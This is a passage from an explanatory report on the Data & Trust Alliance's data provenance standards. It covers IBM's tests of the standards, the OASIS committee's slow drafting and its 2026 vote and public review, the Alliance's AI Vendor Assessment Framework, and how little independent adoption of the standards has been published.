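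On the other hand, a useful test needed a company like IBM, which had a working clearance process, a large flow of real requests and earlier processing times to compare against. A start-up that buys a few datasets a year could not have measured much. IBM also found faults in a draft that it had helped to write, told the Alliance about them and published two of its proposed fixes. IBM itself supplied the caveat about concurrent changes, which weakens the headline figures more than any other.

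Others have dropped that caveat. In OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter*, the committee's proposers, including Cox, presented the two percentages as "results of data provenance standards testing" and did not mention the other changes. Cybersecurity Dive also quoted Montgomery's claim of a "consistent and quantifiable impact" without the caveat. Garrepy had gone further in July 2024, writing that IBM's case study showed how the standards "increased overall data quality", though IBM had reported only early signs.

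### Other tests and later figures

Other organisations also tested the standards. Jesani told Help Net Security that the work with more than 50 organisations "assured us that they add business value and can be adopted", but she gave no results. Garrepy reported that the Alliance had assembled several case studies, including IBM's, which had been published. The others do not seem to have been published since, perhaps partly because of confidentiality. Podnar (2025), in *Use cases and data source mapping*, told the OASIS committee that the data values the Alliance held from its members were under a non-disclosure agreement and would need "significant scrubbing" before she could share them. That would explain why the members' records stay private, but a company could still publish an average processing time without revealing the contents of any dataset.

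IBM has not published a newer clearance figure either. In Stack Overflow's *Scaling enterprise AI lessons in governance and operating models from IBM* (2026), the company describes replacing two weeks of back-and-forth over a business case with the "five or six minutes" it takes to set up an environment in which employees can build an AI tool. The platform connects to privacy and ethics reviews, but the figure does not measure how long IBM takes to clear a dataset.

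## From consortium document to formal standard, 2025–2026

Version 1.0.0 of the provenance standards came from a consortium that deliberately keeps its membership small. The small membership was a handicap, because a label saves the most work when every supplier uses the same one, and a data broker has little reason to fill in a label that only a few customers ask for. In March 2025 the Alliance took the standards to OASIS, where any company that joins can help write them and non-members can comment.

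OASIS (2025) announced a new technical committee that would start from version 1.0.0 and "bring more enterprises to the table". The Alliance's Podnar told Cybersecurity Dive that the text was "about 80% there" and that the sponsors, who "want tools in the marketplace", did not want the rest to take long.

The founding sponsors were Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat, which IBM owns. All five sell technology, whereas the working group behind version 1.0.0 came from many industries. The committee's OASIS page lists Lisa Bobbitt of Cisco, Bryan Bortnick of IBM and Fotis Psallidas of Microsoft as co-chairs.

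### How a text becomes an OASIS standard

An OASIS committee first writes a Committee Specification Draft. More than half of its voting members must approve the draft before it goes out for public review, which lasts at least 30 days. The committee then works through the comments and must hold another, shorter review if it makes any important change. For the draft to become a Committee Specification, two-thirds of the voting members must vote for it and no more than a quarter against it.

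The highest level is an OASIS Standard. It requires at least three parties to state that they have used the specification, and another public review before OASIS's wider membership decides. The provenance committee may never reach that level, since its charter lists only committee specifications and supporting documents as deliverables. That would be a pity, because the three statements could be the first public evidence that anyone besides IBM has used the standards.

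The charter also commits members not to enforce patents against people who need them to implement the specification, so a small data broker could adopt the format without worrying that Cisco or IBM would later ask for a licence fee.

OASIS was premature in promising "de jure" standards, meaning standards with official standing, in its press release, because its approval does not give a text legal force. According to the same release, other bodies later ratify many OASIS standards, and governments refer to some of them in policy and procurement.

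### A late first draft

The charter set targets of mid-2025 for initial drafts and late 2025 for finished standards, but allowed for delays. The committee first met on 8 April 2025. On 30 June, Stefan Hagen, one of the draft's editors, wrote in an OASIS thread that there was "no need to rush fixing names and topologies yet". The next day, in the same thread, Podnar still hoped to publish a draft for comment within about six weeks.

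The draft was still the main item in OASIS's *Proposed agenda for Aug 26 DPS TC meeting* (2025). Podnar, who had convened the committee for the Alliance, left after that meeting. Podnar (2025) told colleagues, "I will be cheering you on from the sidelines", in *Draft meeting minutes for adoption (August 26, 2025)*.

In December Bobbitt was still revising the schema, the machine-readable definition of the fields. According to the minutes (OASIS, 2025), five committee members attended that month's first meeting and were waiting for the Alliance to submit a study of how companies might use the standards. The minutes also record a request for everyone to review a technical report that Hagen had drafted in September. Hagen asked again in January, a few days after Bobbitt had circulated the main text for checking (Cullinane, 2025, *DPS TC Meeting is starting now*).

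None of this suggests a serious dispute. Committee members have other jobs, and OASIS tells prospective members to expect a one-hour meeting about once a month. At that pace, a plan to finish within nine months was optimistic.

### The vote and the public review

On 30 April 2026 Bobbitt moved that the committee approve "Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0" as a draft and send it to public review. The committee had eight voting members, so the motion needed five yes votes. It received six: three from Cisco, two from Blue Street Data and one from IBM. Bobbitt's thread, *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (Bobbitt, 2026), contains no vote from Psallidas or the eighth member, Kate Gallo.

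The five votes from Cisco and Blue Street Data would have been enough, so IBM's vote did not decide the result. Of the 14 people who had proposed the committee a year earlier, only Bobbitt was on the list of voters. The two editors, Hagen and David Kemp, were not. OASIS ties voting rights to attendance, so people without a vote may still have contributed a lot, as the editors clearly did. But six voters from three companies is a small group to approve a text meant for every industry.

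Outsiders can make up for that during public review. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) went out on 13 May and set a deadline of 12 June. OASIS emailed all its members and the Alliance. The committee's mailing list for comments had a technical fault, as Cullinane (2026) reported in *Promoting DPS Public Review*, but a second address worked. At least one outsider, Thomas Schmidt, sent detailed feedback. In *Receipt of dps-prov-meta-0-1-csdpr-01 feedback*, Hagen (2026) apologised for the confusion over the comment channels, split the feedback into separate tickets and promised that the committee would deal with them after the review closed.

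Nearly six months after the deadline, OASIS does not appear to have published a revised draft or a Committee Specification. If the committee still has eight voters, the next approval will take six yes votes, the same number it got in May. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the sponsors had also wanted measures of metadata quality ready for broad use within 12 to 18 months. That period ended in September 2026, apparently with no such measures ready. For now, a company that wants to name a provenance standard in a contract can choose between the Alliance's version 1.0.0 and an OASIS draft that may still change.

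### Changes from version 1.0.0

The two documents have confusingly similar names. Hagen had wanted to call the new one a "schema", but Kemp objected that it is mostly prose defining the metadata and explaining their purpose. The schema is a separate file for software, and Kemp noted that the schema takes precedence if the two conflict. The exchange is in Hagen's *Proposal for name change of data provenance schema spec* (2025).

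Bobbitt worked to keep the new schema aligned with the Alliance's, so a company with records in the old format should be able to reuse much of what it has. The committee also intends to make several changes, described in its discussions and charter.

Version 1.0.0 of the schema nests groups of properties inside one another without naming the groups. Kemp proposed named types, so that the specification can define something like "Source" once and refer to it afterwards. Names also matter for XML, a data format in which every element needs a tag. The Alliance's generator could already export XML, but Kemp argued that the standard can't support the format properly unless the underlying model defines the tags. Podnar agreed. Someone filling in a form would hardly notice the change, but it should help companies' software read each other's records.

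Bobbitt was also extending the schema to sensitive data that are not personal, such as data that identify a business customer. A supplier's list of what each corporate client pays may contain no personal information, but the clients would still not want it in a competitor's model.

The most ambitious change was to attach labels to individual tables and columns. The broker in the call-transcript example could then mark the column of callers' names as personal information and the column of call dates as harmless, and a team that needed only the dates could get quick approval. Column labels would not help with the 12,000 callers who never heard the recorded notice, because their calls are rows scattered through the table. The broker would have to move those rows into a separate table. The charter promised table and column labels, but OASIS's invitation to comment does not mention them.

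The invitation stresses automated validation, and the charter called for tools that generate and check metadata. Validation could mean confirming that a record lists a real country as the storage location, which software can do easily, or confirming that the data are stored there, which is much harder.

The invitation also presents the schema as a way to track the "quality" of data, a term the Alliance had avoided in 2023 because companies could not agree on what it meant. It credits the framework with "over 150 deep dives". By July 2024, Jesani had already reported more than 150 working sessions, so the number probably describes the Alliance's work on version 1.0.0 and not the committee's.

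### The AI Vendor Assessment Framework

While the committee worked on data, the Alliance returned to the question of how buyers should judge vendors, which had prompted the Safeguards. In October 2025 it released the AI Vendor Assessment Framework, a public set of questions and guidance for companies that buy generative AI.

By then the Data & Trust Alliance had become the Data & Trusted AI Alliance. Its release listed nine members: AMD, AT&T, General Motors, IBM, Johnson & Johnson, Mastercard, Nike, Salesforce and UPS. Four of them (General Motors, IBM, Mastercard and Nike) had adopted the Safeguards in 2021. The list was partial, so it does not show which members had left. Chenault and Palmisano were still co-chairs, with Iwata as executive chairman and Jesani as executive director.

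The Alliance had also changed how it described its purpose. In March 2025 it said it existed to help businesses "learn, develop, and adopt responsible data and AI practices". In October it said it focused on "accelerating the deployment of AI" through practices that ensure business value and trust.

The framework starts with baseline questions and adds more detailed ones only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. As a hypothetical example, a buyer might ask whether a writing assistant keeps the text that employees type into it. If the vendor keeps the text, the buyer would want to know where, for how long, whether the vendor trains models on it, and what happens to it when the contract ends. The buyer could skip these questions if the vendor deletes the text at once, whereas a long questionnaire would include them for every vendor.

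The questions cover privacy, security, explainability, compliance, fairness, transparency and intellectual property. They also cover the business case, including the cost of integrating the product, the vendor's stability and whether the product will work at a larger scale. For readers without technical training, the guidance gives examples of "strong" answers. Companies can adapt the framework to other kinds of AI.

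The Safeguards cover one kind of harm in one kind of software from several angles, while fairness is one of seven subjects in the new framework. An employer buying a résumé screener would probably learn more about bias from the Safeguards, and more from the framework about whether the vendor will still be in business in three years.

The framework also differs in combining value and risk in a single cost-benefit analysis. Purchasing teams weigh the two anyway, and doing so early may keep a company from committing to a product before anyone has asked about the risks. But the benefits and harms can fall on different people. If a hiring tool saves recruiters a thousand hours and rejects qualified older applicants, the employer gains the time and the applicants bear most of the harm. Unless the employer decides to weigh the applicants' interests for their own sake, it will count that harm only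 as far as it expects a lawsuit, bad publicity or the loss of good candidates.

Publishing the framework also has a drawback, because vendors can read the examples of strong answers before writing their own. This helps honest vendors learn what buyers expect, but a buyer should probably ask for documents or test results to support any answer that sounds too much like the example.

Five organisations praised the framework in the Alliance's release. Two of them, Mastercard and Transcarent, are members. Howso, a vendor, called it a "game changer" that would replace repetitive questions with a common standard. Howso and Transcarent wrote as if they were already benefiting, but none of the five described a particular purchase or gave a figure.

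### Who uses the provenance standards

IBM, whose tests Montgomery described, still appears to be the only company with a published account of using the standards on real datasets. IBM helped write the standards, so it is not an independent adopter. A 2024 CDP Institute post described them as "still in the early days of adoption", and little has emerged since to change that.

The OASIS charter makes larger claims about influence on other frameworks. It reports that the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, adopted the standards "for its definition of data trust". The AI Alliance's announcement of its trusted data project defines "trusted" to mean that a dataset's provenance and governance are "clear and unambiguous" (AI Alliance, *Open Trusted Data Initiative Launched at the AI Action Summit, Paris*). This is close to the thinking behind the provenance standards, but the announcement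 does not mention them.

The AI Alliance's *Announcing the Open Trusted Data Initiative (OTDI) draft v0.1 dataset specification* refers to Croissant and to the dataset cards of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. It does not credit the provenance standards, though the first draft of the project's criteria would have been a natural place to do so. The project's template for describing a dataset covers sources, licences and processing steps, and the AI Alliance explains there that it adapted the template from Hugging Face's. The provenance standards may still have influenced the people who wrote these documents.

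Even a clear adoption by the AI Alliance would not be independent of IBM. The AI Alliance lists IBM among the organisations contributing to the trusted-data project, and IBM's Lee Cox helped propose the charter that claims the adoption. Salesforce also contributes to the project and is a member of the Data & Trusted AI Alliance.

According to the charter, Hugging Face's "model cards" now include the Data & Trust Alliance's metadata framework, on the AI Alliance's recommendation. A model card describes a trained model, while the provenance standards describe datasets, so it is unclear what was included or where. Hugging Face does not seem to have announced such a change. Anyone can write a card for a model they upload, so the claim could be true of a few cards but not of the platform's standard template.

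The claim about the EDM Council, a trade association for data management, is partly a forecast. The Alliance had mapped its fields to the Council's framework for managing data in the cloud, and the charter predicted "full alignment" in the next edition. Mapping shows which fields correspond but does not require anyone to use them. The Council does not appear to have confirmed the prediction.

Outside these organisations, a small software project has built tools and teaching examples on version 1.0.0, and credits the Alliance on its *Credits and Attribution* page. This is modest but useful evidence that a developer can implement the standards from the published documents. The sponsors' statements in OASIS's 2025 press release are weaker evidence. Microsoft, for example, promised to work towards industry standards but did not commit to attaching a provenance record to any dataset.

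No regulator appears to have cited the standards. An employee of the US National Security Agency was among those who proposed the OASIS committee, and the agency's representative at OASIS confirmed the agency's support. But the NSA is an intelligence agency, and its support does not oblige companies to follow the standards.

Nobody has published an independent count of users either. One would be hard to make, because an Alliance record normally goes only to the buyer. By contrast, the ODI reports that more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone carry Croissant metadata. Hugging Face generates those files automatically, so the number mostly reflects one platform's decision rather than publishers' choices. But it also suggests that a format can spread quickly when a platform builds it in and suppliers don't have to fill in anything. The Alliance's standards have no comparable platform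 behind them, and they require facts about consent and permitted use that software often cannot determine.

In October 2026, NISO, an American standards body for libraries and publishing, announced plans for its own metadata model in *NISO to Develop Metadata Model for Provenance and Attribution in AI Systems* (NISO, 2026). Suppliers may therefore soon have another format to consider.
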